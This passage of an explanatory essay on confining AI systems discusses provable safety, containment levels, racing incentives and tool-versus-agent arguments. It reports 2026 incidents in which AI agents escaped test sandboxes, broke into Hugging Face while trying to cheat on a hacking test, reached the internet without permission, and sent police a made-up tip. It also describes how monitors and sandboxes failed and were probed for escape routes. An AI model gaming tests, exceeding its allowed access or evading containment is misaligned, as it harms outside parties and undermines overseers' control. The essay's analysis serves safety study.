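Some of this year's results also suggest that a proof can be valuable even when nobody reads it. Alpöge and Claude proved the Riemann hypothesis, a 167-year-old question about prime numbers. TechRadar's *Claude helps Anthropic mathematician solve a 167-year-old math problem* explains that they released the proof only in Lean because an early draft in ordinary mathematical prose was over 250,000 pages long. Claude also proved Valiant's conjecture, a 1979 claim about which calculations have efficient shortcuts, and Lean accepted the proof. NDTV's *Claude Claims Breakthrough In 47-Year-Old Math Problem* quotes Anthropic's note published with the files,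 which says, "No human mathematician has checked the proof."

Many mathematicians find this unsatisfying. Aaronson (2026), in *The Mathocalypse*, described the 372 results that OpenAI released on 6 October, some with Lean certificates and almost none of which anyone had yet understood. His wife, the complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz, had worked towards one of them for as long as he had known her, and told him that the paper was impossible to read without help from an AI. El Mostrador reports that the Royal Spanish Mathematical Society holds that a correct answer is not yet a proof the community can understand. A bare 1 would be worth far less to these people than a readable argument, though it would be enough for an engineer who only needs to know whether a component meets its specification.

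### From theorems to actions

In *Provably safe systems*, Tegmark and Omohundro (2023) proposed extending the method to everything a powerful AI does. They argue that an AI's computations are dangerous only if they lead to harmful actions, so people don't need to understand the AI. People can instead set precise limits on what may happen and require the AI to prove that each action it recommends stays within them. A door lock, for instance, would open only for a command that came with a valid proof. Tegmark and Omohundro consider this the only way to guarantee control of advanced AI.

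Tegmark and Omohundro expected progress in automated theorem proving to make such proofs increasingly routine, and so far they have been right. When Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code was new, Galois' *Claude Can (Sometimes) Prove It* reported that it could complete many complex proof steps but still needed an expert to manage it. In August 2026, a team of Anthropic's agents finished the Fermat translation in a little under two weeks. Proofs are quickly getting easier to write, so the main difficulty is now the other half of the proposal, the claim that people can model physical, digital and social systems precisely enough for the proofs to mean something.

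The claim is most believable for software, because a program is already a formal object. Galois notes that people have used provers to verify cryptographic libraries, compilers and operating systems. A confined AI could write a program and prove that it meets the specification, so the buyer would not have to trust the AI. But the proof covers only what the specification mentions. An encryption program may compute the right output and still reveal the key through the time it takes, as in the timing channels that worried Lampson.

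Some designs are nearly as suitable. In October Anthropic reported that Claude had designed quantum circuits that beat the best published ones, and Infobae mentions one that cut the resources needed for the most demanding step of an optimisation algorithm by a factor of about 12. The computation such a circuit should perform is exactly defined, and anyone can count the circuit's operations. A bridge is harder to check. An AI can prove that the stresses stay below a limit if the steel has a certain strength, but no proof can establish that the supplier delivered that steel.

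A proof about a physical object is always a proof about a model of it. The Navier–Stokes result is an extreme example. The theorem is true of the equations, which treat a fluid as continuous, but no real fluid can move infinitely fast, so the theorem marks a point at which the equations stop describing water. The AI researcher Ben Goertzel, whom Yampolskiy quotes, doubted that "provably safe" AI was feasible, partly because the next revision of physics could make a proof irrelevant. Goertzel meant proofs about the AI itself, which Tegmark and Omohundro's scheme does not need, but his objection applies equally to a model of the world the AI acts on. PSI's chief executive, Matt Pines, made the same distinction between mathematics and physics in UA.News' *AI at PSI helped solve an 18-year quantum computing problem*, saying that in physics, experiments still have to confirm what the computer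 finds.

Proofs are harder to get in medicine. The tuberculosis laboratory would like a molecule with a proof that it cures the disease without harming the liver, but nobody can express "without harming the liver" in a formal language, because nobody has a complete model of a liver. The chemists could specify that the molecule is stable, that it fits the bacterial protein in a simulation and that it contains no structures known to be toxic. An AI could prove all of this about a molecule that ruins the liver ten years later, and the proof might make the chemists less careful. Proofs could still help with narrower questions, such as whether a trial of a given size would detect a given improvement nine times out of ten if the stated assumptions hold.

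Tegmark and Omohundro's claim about social systems is the weakest part of their case, because a program can check very little in policy or advice. It can confirm that a budget adds up, but not that a tax is fair or that a treaty will last. Most of what people pay for, including most freelance work, has no formal specification either.

### Harm from correct answers

An answer that anyone can check can still be dangerous. Much of the encryption that banks use depends on how hard it is to split a very large number into its two prime factors. If a confined AI finds the factors of a bank's number, anyone can confirm them by multiplying. But because the factors are correct, a thief can also use them to impersonate the bank.

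People can also draw the wrong conclusion from a correct result. After the Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture was proved, the computer scientist Pedro Domingos told his 137,000 followers that the dream of quantum supremacy was dead, meaning that quantum computers would not outperform ordinary ones. Aaronson replied that the theorem rules out only one kind of advantage, which he and Ambainis had never expected to exist, and doesn't affect the use of quantum computers for factoring or simulating chemistry. An investor who sold shares in a quantum computing company because of Domingos's post would have been reacting to a theorem that has little to do with the technology.

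Keepers can limit both dangers by choosing the theorem themselves and deciding beforehand whether they could accept an output of 1. This protects them in the same way as inspecting a list of permitted answers in advance. It fails if the AI may choose what to prove, because a hostile system could then pick the truths most likely to be misused or misread.

Requiring outputs that anyone can check limits the AI to questions people already know how to state, and in much of research, the hard part is finding the right way to state the question. Mathematicians have many exact unsolved questions, some more than a century old, but the tuberculosis laboratory has very few.

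## The case that confinement is for training and testing

Every design described so far keeps the AI in its box for good and tries to get useful work out of it there. Babcock and colleagues agreed with Vinge that confinement is no long-term answer. They proposed a more modest use for the box, as a place to study an AI until its developers have made it safe by other means, and they named value learning and corrigibility as two such means. In value learning, the AI learns what people value and acts to further it. A corrigible AI helps its creators find and correct its faults, or at least doesn't resist their attempts. An AI with both properties would need no box, but developers are very unlikely to get them right on the first attempt, so they need the box to find their mistakes.

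This changes what counts as a useful output. The tuberculosis laboratory wants a molecule, but developers testing an AI want to know how it behaves, which they can learn from its logs and scores. Eventually, the most valuable output is the AI itself. A model with a trillion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) takes up 8 trillion bits at 8 bits per parameter, and releasing it means giving up any limit on bandwidth. The box therefore protects people only while the model is inside, and after the release their safety depends on what the developers learned and fixed beforehand.

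Even a test can be dangerous. In *The AGI Containment Problem*, the same three researchers imagined a very capable AI trained to maximize its score in Super Mario Brothers. Human players have found bugs that let them set the score to the largest number the game can store, about 2.1 billion. An AI might find those bugs too, then notice that the software reporting its score can handle larger numbers, and break into the computer that runs the game to get one. It would do this only to raise its score, with no interest in freedom.

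They therefore wanted a container not only to block internet access but also to keep the AI from altering its own logs, keep simultaneous experiments from communicating, and let developers repeat a test exactly and restore the hardware afterwards.

### Light, medium and heavy containment

Babcock, Kramár and Yampolskiy sorted containment measures by what they cost the people who use them.

| Level | Cost to the developers | Examples |
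|---|---|---|
| Light | Small, like adopting a software library | A network firewall; an off-button within reach |
| Medium | A noticeable loss of performance or ease of development | Keeping the AI from building up information about its researchers between runs |
| Heavy | A severe loss of performance, ease of development or usefulness | Allowing only a few yes-or-no answers; putting the data centre somewhere very inaccessible |

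By this measure the low-bandwidth oracle is heavy containment. The levels describe how much a measure hinders researchers, which needn't match how secure it is. A measure can also change level. Babcock and colleagues would count a reliable mechanism that slows nothing down as medium if it didn't work with the researchers' usual tools, but only until somebody made it compatible. Some of the conflict between security and usefulness therefore exists only because nobody has done the ordinary engineering work to remove it.

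Babcock and colleagues also warned that a secure container can still fail because of the people around it. A researcher who runs into a limitation may break something essential to security to get around it. They thought this most likely when the container doesn't work with common software or is a nuisance to set up. Even an air gap is vulnerable, since developers may add connections to solve a technical problem. Heavy containment can therefore protect people less than lighter measures if its users keep bypassing it. Babcock and colleagues expected researchers to reject heavy containment anyway, partly because of competition, but thought responsible ones would accept medium measures that kept costs within the same order of magnitude.

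### Escapes and pauses in 2026

The most complete real-world test of these ideas began in July 2026, when OpenAI models escaped an isolated environment for testing hacking skills and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform where people share AI models and data. OpenAI and Anthropic both tightened their confinement of AI models over the following months.

| Date in 2026 | What happened |
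|---|---|
| 21 July | OpenAI disclosed that its models were responsible for the break-in |
| 18 August | OpenAI reported a two-week pause in some training and kept its largest planned run on hold |
| 20 September | An OpenAI model in training gained limited internet access, and the company paused its frontier training |
| 1 October | OpenAI resumed frontier training |
| 9 October | Anthropic announced that it was withdrawing live internet access across its internal evaluations |
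| 23 October | OpenAI described how it trains frontier models without live internet access |
| 18 November | OpenAI set out how its safeguards change as a model gains access |

Anthropic paused some training. According to Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026), teams it moved to other work had to meet security criteria before returning to their usual jobs.

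The July break-in resembled the Super Mario story. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) identifies cheating as a primary cause, as the agents were looking for answers to their test. The test had 898 tasks, including 198 (22%) that no OpenAI model had ever solved. Those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that the agents discussed with each other during the incident. The intrusion did not raise the agents' scores. Most of them already had the right answer, but wrongly believed that the grading program would also check how they had obtained it.

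In response to OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic reviewed 141,006 of its own evaluation runs and found three incidents in which Claude reached the internet from an outside partner's test environment or while interacting with one. That review missed some transcripts, and in August Anthropic found a fourth incident, from January. It then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts.

Many of the later findings involved no escape, because the tests ran on the live web. Search Engine Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* describes how Claude Haiku 4.5, while working through example tasks on randomly chosen pages, sent the Philadelphia police an invented tip about an unsolved homicide. Its instructions had not forbidden it to submit forms. The department's system marked the tip as spam. Another model submitted a real government form after its practice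 copy failed to load or the model closed it by accident.

Anthropic considered these cases much less serious than the earlier break-ins. But The Tribune's *Anthropic restricts internet access in internal AI evaluations after Claude bypasses safeguards* reports that the company withdrew live internet access across its internal evaluations until it could establish that its safeguards and monitoring were reliable.

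### The offline world

A model that will browse the web for customers needs somewhere to practise. OpenAI built what it calls an offline world, a large store of indexed web pages that models can search and read without contacting a real site. In its statement of 23 October, quoted in ETV Bharat's *After A String Of Rogue AI Incidents* (2026), the company says that models "can still learn to browse, search, and use applications" there. They keep their web browsers, computer-use tools and coding environments, but can communicate only with agents that OpenAI has authorised.

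Training plausibly loses little this way. A model researching a question online has to choose search terms, judge which pages to believe and decide which links to follow, and it can train all of those skills on pages saved last month. For some purposes a saved page is better than a live one. It is the same on every visit, so researchers can repeat a test exactly, as *The AGI Containment Problem* recommended. Submitting a form on a saved page also sends nothing to the outside world. If Claude had filled in a copy of the police form, Anthropic would have discovered the same fault and no one would have received a false tip.

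OpenAI says that live internet access isn't necessary for training or for "most evaluation", according to Engadget's *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training*. The company is judging its own product, but it has trained its best models without it since 1 October. "Most" suggests that some evaluations do need live access. Anthropic, for example, moved some public evaluations offline and gave up others. The hardest to move are presumably those that depend on today's news, on an outside company's service, or on a site that responds to what the visitor does. Developers can simulate some of these, but they then learn how the model handles the simulation rather than the real thing.

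A store of pages can also lack the one page that a task requires. The model that reached the internet on 20 September was trying to work out from clues who wrote a blog post. Diario TI's *OpenAI aísla de Internet el entrenamiento de sus modelos más avanzados* reports that it looked for a way out after its search tool gave no useful results. In July, too, most of the trouble came from tasks that no model had solved. When a box lacks something a task needs, the model does worse at the task and has more reason to look outside.

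Developers can fill the gaps in the store or train models to give up gracefully. OpenAI is doing more of the latter by rewarding models that recognise a broken task, ask for clarification or stop safely.

### Why the separation is incomplete

Even the offline world is not completely separate from outside networks. According to Diario TI, OpenAI acknowledges that it needs some connections to run and monitor its experiments. People can't monitor a machine that sends nothing out, or stop it remotely if it receives nothing.

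The number of people involved makes this harder. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI θα εκπαιδεύει τα προηγμένα μοντέλα της χωρίς πρόσβαση στο διαδίκτυο* (2026) cites an anonymous OpenAI security engineer, who explained that training requires many tools and resources, and that thousands of researchers build, change and test the environments. Each change could open an unintended path. The engineer still thought the problem was tractable, according to *OpenAI Cuts Off Frontier AI Models From Live Internet*.

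Before resuming training in October, OpenAI had its most capable hacking models attack the new arrangement. The models worked in isolated copies of OpenAI's systems, with access to code and configuration details, and tried to reach an outside server or cross internal boundaries. They found previously unknown software flaws, ways out of virtual machines (programs that imitate a separate computer), and covert channels in shared hardware. *The AGI Containment Problem* had suggested a similar test ten years earlier, with a human security expert in the AI's position.

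OpenAI says the agents found no route to the internet that they could easily exploit while hiding from its monitors. This does not rule out difficult or conspicuous routes, and *Securing our frontier model training environment* has a section on novel paths to the internet that the agents found. OpenAI says it used these discoveries to strengthen its defences, but outside evaluators cautioned that they had not verified every fix. The result also applies only to the models that did the attacking. The next model may be better at finding a way out, so OpenAI will need to keep repeating the exercise, and it has set aside computing power to do so continuously.

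The exercise also shows that a confined AI can do valuable work, although here the work consisted largely of improving the box. These agents worked in isolation and reported flaws, which engineers could check and repair. Some of the repairs went into free software that many other organisations use.

If a determined model might escape its confinement, the monitors have to catch it. On 20 September they flagged the model's behaviour in less than 15 minutes, and a person started reviewing it soon afterwards. But the automatic shutdown failed, and the run continued for about two and a half hours until someone cancelled it by hand. IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情* reports that OpenAI has since built a "control room" that can stop a model's output within 35 seconds of an order. Someone or something still has to recognise the problem and give that order.

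Anthropic tried to remove that delay. Its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a classifier (a program that sorts behaviour into categories) that looks for attempts to escape a test or for unexpected internet access. When it detects either, it blocks the action before it runs, ends the task and alerts a person.

### What isolation costs

A full air gap would remove the outside connections, but it would also separate researchers from their experiments. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher, argued that cutting AI data centres off from the internet would in effect mean moving the research teams into them, in Iowa or elsewhere. He doubted that the security gain would justify this for a company that did it alone.

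A researcher can now start an experiment from another city, notice a problem an hour later, correct it and start again. With an air gap, somebody would have to be in the building for each of these steps. A company with thousands of researchers and several data centres would have to relocate most of the researchers or leave them waiting for colleagues on site. In the terms of Babcock and colleagues, this is heavy containment, the sort that tempts people to bypass it by plugging in a cable. An air gap also wouldn't stop every covert channel, as the OpenAI researcher Noam Brown pointed out in remarks reported in *OpenAI Researcher Warns Air-Gapped Computers Can Talk Through Heat. Technically, He’s Right* (Dellinger, 2026).

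OpenAI's less drastic measures also slowed its research. The company's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) refers to "great cost and delays to frontier research". Immediately after the July incident, OpenAI stopped running its frontier models in research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools that could reach the internet. It then decided case by case which work could resume, and in mid-August a significant number of workloads were still waiting. The pauses in training lasted two weeks in the summer and 11 days in September.

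These delays came mostly from rebuilding the environment, which a company has to do only occasionally. Monitoring is continuous, and OpenAI estimated that it takes roughly 20% as much computing power as running the monitored models.

Using a fifth more computing power and waiting several more weeks is a noticeable burden but not a crippling one, so this counts as medium containment. Babcock and colleagues were right that a leading developer would accept a burden of that size. But they had hoped developers would adopt the measures before they were needed, and OpenAI adopted the strictest ones only after its models had broken into another company.

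### Widening access in stages

Models that stay in the offline world can't earn their developers much. OpenAI sells agents that use live websites and apps for its customers, so its models have to leave the offline world at some point. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November, sets out a different form of protection for each stage of a model's life.

| Stage | What the model can reach | Main protection |
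|---|---|---|
| Research | Stored web pages and tools inside a sandbox, an isolated environment for running programs | The sandbox |
| Internal use | The wider internet, the staff's messaging system, company code and infrastructure | The model's alignment, blocking safeguards and live monitoring |
| Public release | Live websites and apps, on customers' behalf | Safeguards against misuse and misalignment on a large scale |

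Alignment here means that the model behaves as its developers intend and responds to human oversight. Developers also monitor models during research, and OpenAI says the July incident showed that it cannot rely on sandboxes alone to restrain highly capable models. But when an employee gives a model access to the company's code and the live web, most of the confinement is gone, and people have to rely more on the model's alignment and the programs that monitor it.

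The plan resembles Yampolskiy's levels of communication, but without the resets. OpenAI's models keep what they learned in training, and the last stage is general use. The tuberculosis laboratory would receive such a model only at that stage, and could then let it read patient records and write at length about new molecules. The model would not be in a box unless the laboratory built one.

A lot therefore depends on the decision to move a model out of confinement. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards. Ideally this would be a safety case, an evidence-based argument like those used in the aviation and nuclear industries. OpenAI calls that an aspiration and concedes that such arguments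 are harder to make about AI models, because they behave in new ways at each new level of ability. It hasn't published a test for ending the offline policy, which will last until better safeguards "justify broader internet access", in words quoted by Engadget.

### Whether behaviour in the box predicts behaviour outside

The approach assumes that developers can predict from a model's behaviour in the box how it will behave elsewhere. The main objection, which Yampolskiy's levels also faced, is that an AI that knows it is being tested has reason to behave well until it passes. The July agents show that models do think about how people grade them. Some read the published description of their test and spent days trying to satisfy a condition that OpenAI's version didn't include. They wanted a higher score on a hacking test, but a model could reason the same way about a safety test.

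After the incident, OpenAI also built an evaluation of how often a model attacks the infrastructure around it during the hacking test. The rate could fall by a factor of more than 100 when the model ran with the instructions and surrounding software that ChatGPT uses in public. This is reassuring for customers, who use that setting, but it also means that a rate measured in one setting can be wrong by a factor of 100 in another. If a model attacked its surroundings in 1 run out of 10,000 with the public instructions but 1 run out of 100 in another setting, developers who had tested it only with the public instructions would be badly unprepared for the other setting. Customers write their own instructions and connect models to systems that the developers have never seen, so nobody can test every setting in advance.

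Rare behaviour is difficult to catch even when the test setting matches the setting of use. Anthropic's first review found three incidents in 141,006 runs, or about one in 47,000 if each incident was a single run. At that rate, a developer who ran 10,000 tests would have an 81% chance of seeing no incident, while a million uses would produce about 21. The models were taking hacking tests without their normal safeguards, so the rate in ordinary use is probably much lower, but ordinary use also involves far more runs than any test.

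The best reply to the objection is that developers don't have to predict everything from tests in the box. If they widen access gradually, each stage can reveal faults the previous one missed, while the model can still do only limited damage. For example, OpenAI reports that it replayed a small set of real situations in which a model had misbehaved during internal use, this time with new safeguards. The safeguards caught considerably more of the misbehaviour, and OpenAI judged everything they missed to be of low severity. Real situations are better evidence than invented ones, but a replay can include only faults somebody has already noticed.

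In 2026 people often noticed problems late. One OpenAI team saw an agent with forbidden internet access in late May, about six weeks before the Hugging Face break-in, but the leaders who responded to the first security alarm in July did not understand the extent of the problem. Anthropic discovered the false police tip ten weeks after Claude sent it. The records already contained this information, and better monitoring can shorten such delays. OpenAI estimates that its current system would have alerted its security team more than a day before the models breached Hugging Face.

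Monitoring helps much less against a model that behaves well in the box because it expects wider access later. The incidents of 2026 provide little evidence about that danger, because all of these models misbehaved during tests or internal use, where their developers could find out and respond. Staged access works well for faults that a model shows early, but for a fault that it conceals until the last stage, developers would need evidence about its motives as well as its conduct.

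## The case that competition will open the box

OpenAI's plan to widen access in stages assumes that a developer can choose when to open the box, but competition may take that choice away. Even if a confined AI is useful, a freer one is more useful, so developers who confine their AI will either loosen the restrictions or lose to competitors who do.

Sotala (2016), in *Disjunctive AI risk scenarios*, drew on an earlier survey with Yampolskiy to argue that confinement works only if the AI's owners want to keep it confined. A perfect box built by one careful group does little good if another group later builds an AI and frees it on purpose.

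The most ordinary motive is profit. Businesses automate what they can, and a company that puts an AI in charge of something has to give it whatever freedom the job requires. Its competitors must then do the same or fall behind. Sotala expected this pressure to begin while AI systems were still narrow and to grow as they became more general. The one restraint he saw was the risk that a malfunctioning AI could ruin its owner. But that risk mostly deters large, established companies, which gives start-ups an opening. It doesn't always deter the large ones either. Knight Capital lost $440 million in 2012 through a software fault, and its industry still trusts algorithms with enormous sums.

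Armies face a harsher form of the same pressure. Sotala noted that the US military wanted to move people from "in the loop", where someone must order each use of force, to "on the loop", where someone supervises and can step in. Operators of some missile defences already had only seconds to accept or override the computer's plan.

Other owners might release an AI because they think it wrong to imprison a mind, or because they believe, correctly or not, that it is safe. Someone who is dying or losing a war might release a dangerous AI for even a small chance that it would save them. Sotala (2018), in *Some conceptual highlights from “Disjunctive Scenarios of Catastrophic AI Risk”*, added criminals and terrorists. Each motive may be rare, but only one owner has to act on it for an AI to be released. If twenty groups each had an independent 5% chance of releasing such an AI in a given year,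 the chance of at least one release that year would be 64%.

An AI can also end up in control while the box stays shut. People may lack the time or confidence to question its advice, and following it protects them from blame. A manager at the tuberculosis laboratory will have to explain a mistake made by overruling the oracle, but not one made by obeying it.

In an exchange on a forum for AI safety researchers, Sotala complained that the best-known papers on boxing, including those by Chalmers, Yampolskiy, Armstrong and Babcock, discuss only whether a box can contain an AI. Readers could easily conclude that a secure box would be enough. He thought the stronger objection was that a secure box does nothing about anybody else's AI. Another participant replied that everyone who had done useful work on oracles already knew this. That person thought the world would end if several organisations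 had oracles for any length of time, and that the real question was whether a group with the only oracle for six months could use it to save the world. Researchers avoided saying so in public, the participant said, because it sounds too much like asking to run the universe. Sotala answered that in that case the public was still hearing the weaker argument.

He was right that it is the weaker argument, though Vinge had raised competition in 1993. How much the stronger argument matters depends on what the box is for. A cure for tuberculosis still cures people if a rival company has an unconfined AI, although the laboratory may lose the patent. But a box meant to protect the world from dangerous AI fails as soon as someone else runs such an AI without a box.

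### A race between two teams

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race in which several teams can trade safety for speed to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability c, drawn at random between 0 and µ, and chooses a level of safety s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete precautions). Precautions slow a team down, so the team with the highest c − s wins. Its AI then succeeds with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

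A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is the enmity between the teams. When e is 1, each team thinks the other's success would be as bad as a disaster.

If two such enemies have µ = 1, neither knows how capable either team is, and both take full precautions, each has an even chance of winning and an expected payoff of 0.5. If either one alone cuts its safety to 0.95, its chance of winning rises to about 55% and its expected payoff to 0.549 × 0.95 = 0.521, so both are tempted to cut.

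| Safety level of both teams | Expected payoff of each | Payoff of a team that cuts its safety by 0.05 | Does the cut pay? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0.500 | 0.521 | Yes |
| 0.8 | 0.400 | 0.412 | Yes |
| 0.6 | 0.300 | 0.302 | Yes |
| 0.5 | 0.250 | 0.247 | No |

The two teams stop at 0.5. The winner's AI then causes a disaster half the time, so each team's expected payoff is half what it would have been if both had stayed careful.

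The general formula comes from weighing a very small cut, ε. With n teams, the cut raises a team's chance of winning by ε/µ, and winning instead of losing is worth s × e, so the gain is εse/µ. The loss is the added risk of disaster in the races the team would have won anyway, which is ε/n. The two are equal when

s = µ / (en),

and the teams take full precautions if µ is at least en. With five enemies instead of two, safety falls to 0.2 and the risk of disaster rises to 80%. If the two teams dislike each other only half as much (e = 0.5), both take full precautions.

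If the two enemy teams in the race know each other's capabilities as well as their own, the risk rises from 50% to 67%, because teams that find they are nearly level give up nearly all their precautions.

For boxes, the most interesting quantity in the model is µ, which measures how much capability matters compared with the speed a team gains by dropping its precautions. If µ is 2 instead of 1, even two bitter enemies take full precautions. The model therefore implies that competition opens only the boxes that slow a team down a lot, which is a good reason to do the engineering work that lets teams contain their systems without losing much speed.

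The model is also much simpler than the AI industry. It has one race and one prize, whereas real companies sell competing products side by side and the runner-up still earns money, which should make them less desperate to win. On the other hand, the model assumes that only the winner can cause a disaster. In 2026, AIs from several companies broke into outside systems during tests, so a laboratory that is losing the race can do damage too.

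### Tools and agents

In 2012 Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, argued that advanced AI need not act in the world. His essay, part of a critique of the institute that later became MIRI, can still be read in a forum post titled *Holden Karnofsky’s Singularity Institute Objection 2*. His example was Google Maps, which scores possible routes and displays the best one but doesn't drive the car. He distinguished this kind of AI, a tool, from an agent. Both calculate which action would best achieve some aim, given the data they have, but an agent then carries out the action, while a tool explains it to the user.

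Karnofsky thought a tool in this sense would have no motives that needed restraining, and so no reason to trick anyone. He expected tools to be extraordinarily useful, and since nearly all software already worked this way, he thought people should picture advanced AI as a tool by default.

He had heard the objection that people would build agents anyway to get ahead of their rivals. He replied that anyone who did so would be ignoring ordinary caution out of greed, and would also ignore theories of safe AI. He proposed security measures to stop people from launching unsafe agents. That may be sound advice, but it implies that the tool needs outside protection from competition.

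The independent writer Gwern Branwen answered him at length in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, which makes an economic argument and an argument about learning.

The economic argument is that the person who approves each action becomes the bottleneck. Suppose the tuberculosis laboratory takes nine hours to plan an experiment and a chemist takes one hour to check the plan. Dropping the check would save a tenth of the time. If an AI does the planning in six minutes, the check takes up 60 of the 66 minutes, and dropping it would make the work 11 times as fast. As the AI gets better, the check slows the work by a larger factor. The check may also become less valuable. Gwern writes that in chess played with computer help, the human partners at first chose most of the moves, but from about 2007 their mistakes increasingly decided games.

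His second argument is that agents learn better because they can choose what to learn from. Suppose a chemist wants to find the concentration at which a compound starts to kill bacteria, somewhere between 0 and 1,024 units. Testing concentrations at random, the chemist would need on the order of a thousand tests to find the threshold to within one unit, but choosing each concentration to halve the remaining range would take only ten. Gwern also points to AlphaGo, the Go program, which reached professional level by imitating human games but became superhuman by playing against itself.

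The learning argument supports building agents but gives little reason to let them out, because an AI can be an agent inside its box. AlphaGo played itself inside a computer. In the bacteria example, the AI only has to name the next concentration for a chemist to test, and Karnofsky had allowed his tools to request more data in this way. Many of Gwern's other examples, such as deciding which part of an input deserves more computation, happen entirely inside the machine. The economic argument does weigh against confinement, because a customer who wants a flight booked needs something that can reach the airline.

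*Tools want to become agents*, a forum post, adds that a tool AI asked for the best plan would often recommend turning the tool into an agent, since the AI is its owner's most effective resource. The owner can reject that plan, but will know that the alternatives are less effective.

### What the companies actually sold

Gwern has been right about the market. Claude Code, which Anthropic launched in 2025, edits files and runs programs. OpenAI's Dots, according to Engadget, browse the web and use apps on their owners' behalf. *Aren't AIs just tools?*, an If Anyone Builds It web page that accompanies a book co-written by Yudkowsky, explains that agents make business sense and that users want them.

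Karnofsky expected most advanced AI to be tools. That has not held up, but agents still use his two steps. A language model can only produce text, so to act, it writes a command that ordinary software runs. That software can show the command to a person before running it. Turning on this review is a commercial decision, and Gwern's bottleneck counts against it.

He was wrong, however, to expect no trickery, as the cheating behind the Hugging Face break-in showed. OpenAI reports that its earlier models would stop and return to the user when they hit a limit of their sandbox. A newer model, which can work towards a goal for a long time, often kept trying and looked for ways to act outside the sandbox. Customers pay for this persistence, but it makes models harder to confine.

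The products fit the learning argument less well. OpenAI trains its agents by rewarding them for what they do, as Gwern would expect. But Gwern himself was struck by how well GPT-3, a model from 2020, could imitate agents after training only to predict a fixed set of text. This counts against Karnofsky, because agent-like behaviour appeared in a system that nobody had trained to act. It also shows how much a system can learn without acting.

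No one knows how much money is at stake, but a RAND report, *Quantifying AI's Economic Potential* (Sytsma, 2025), makes a careful attempt to estimate it. The report simulates the years from 2025 to 2045 in a "Tool World", where AI only assists people, and an "Agent World", where it can replace them and copy itself. On average, the economy grew 3.8 percentage points a year faster in the Agent World and was three to four times larger by the end. The median gap was 2.6 points, which compounds to an economy about 1.7 times as large after twenty years, so a minority of extreme runs must account for much of the average. The Tool World did better in about 2% of the runs.

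These figures depend on assumptions that favour agents. Sytsma assumes that somebody has solved agents' safety problems, and he defines Tool World as limited by the growth of the human population. He also estimates that, to make up for giving up agents, benefits such as safety or stability would have to be worth 1.2 to 2.8 times a year's output. Without discounting, a one in ten chance of losing thirty years' output is a larger expected loss, equal to three years' output. But a country or company that held back would bear most of the cost itself, while sharing the benefit of avoiding the disaster with the whole world.

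### What might keep the box shut

Competition doesn't always favour giving agents more freedom, because some customers want restrictions. A bank that gives an agent access to its payment system will bear the loss if something goes wrong, so it may well prefer an agent that cannot send money. Gwern accepts that regulation and the fear of rare, very large losses could slow the adoption of agents or stop it in places. But customers pay only for protection they need themselves. Hugging Face was not a customer of the agents that broke into it, and no buyer had a commercial reason to insist that those agents stay in their sandbox.

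Liability law could give companies a reason to keep their agents confined. In the newsletter *Import AI 447*, Anthropic co-founder Clark (2026) quotes a paper that calls for "liability regimes that internalize tail risk", meaning that those who release an agent should pay for its rare disasters. Suppose an unconfined agent has a 99% chance of earning its owner $5 million and a 1% chance of doing $1 billion of damage. The expected damage is $10 million, so a rich company that had to pay for it would keep the agent confined. A start-up worth $10 million can't lose more than that, so its expected loss is only $100,000 and it would release the agent. Liability law would therefore address Sotala's point about start-ups only if it also made small companies carry insurance.

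Rivals could also agree to take full precautions. In the race between two teams, such an agreement would double each team's expected payoff, but either could still gain a little by cheating, so the agreement needs inspectors. Outsiders can't see whether a company's training computers browse the web, though anyone can see whether its product does.

The companies describe their position similarly. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports a growing consensus among AI leaders that a slowdown may soon be necessary and that no laboratory can risk slowing down alone. In July more than 1,200 employees of leading laboratories, including Anthropic's chief executive and OpenAI's chief scientist, signed a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". According to Fortune (2026), they asked the US government to help build tools for slowing AI development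 if that ever becomes necessary. The Decoder notes that such tools don't exist yet and that the signatories disagree among themselves. Gizmodo reported that Anthropic had already said a worldwide slowdown "would likely be a good thing" if it were possible. These are requests for an agreement that nobody has yet had to keep.

### How far the restrictions of 2026 reached

Anthropic and OpenAI nevertheless announced restrictions on their models' internet access within two weeks of each other in October, though no treaty required it. OpenAI had also paused some training in the summer, when its chief executive, Sam Altman, said that "getting AI safety right is more important than any company's momentum". These events show that a laboratory can slow down alone, at least for weeks. But eWeek points out that the summer pause was narrower than the word suggests, and Axios observes that neither company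 is stopping.

The October restrictions applied to research, not to products. ynet's *גם ההגנות לא הספיקו*, an Israeli report on both announcements, explains that OpenAI changed its training environment and did not remove browsing for users. Anthropic's restriction covered its internal evaluations. Anthropic says its separate rules for hacking tests, which require a sandbox with no internet access by default, "do not apply to customers using safeguarded models like Claude Fable 5".

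This is roughly what we would expect from the racing model. Training on stored pages takes a company some extra time and computing power, but its customers lose nothing they can see. Removing web access from a product would quickly send those customers to a competitor. Even the research restriction lasts only until OpenAI, which faces pressure from rivals, is satisfied with its safeguards.

Some restraint did reach the products in other forms. Both companies have released some models to selected partners first and delayed others. Claims Journal's *OpenAI Models Hacked Another Company's Systems by Mistake* (2026) reports that the U.S. government considered limiting foreign access to two of Anthropic's models and dropped the idea after the company added guardrails. OpenAI released its new models widely only after weeks of talks with officials. In both cases the pressure came from the government,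 which could have restricted sales, and a competitor can't remove that pressure by being less careful.

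## How much usefulness is lost when information is withheld

How much usefulness an AI loses in a box depends on what the box withholds and on the job the AI has to do. Anthropic and OpenAI restricted live internet access in research but not in their products, implying that the web matters much less for research than for the work their products do.

A box can withhold four things from an AI, and the tuberculosis laboratory would miss each for a different reason. They are stored knowledge, such as textbooks and published papers; fresh information, such as news that a drug trial failed last week; private data about the task, such as the laboratory's own results and its patients' records; and the chance to experiment.

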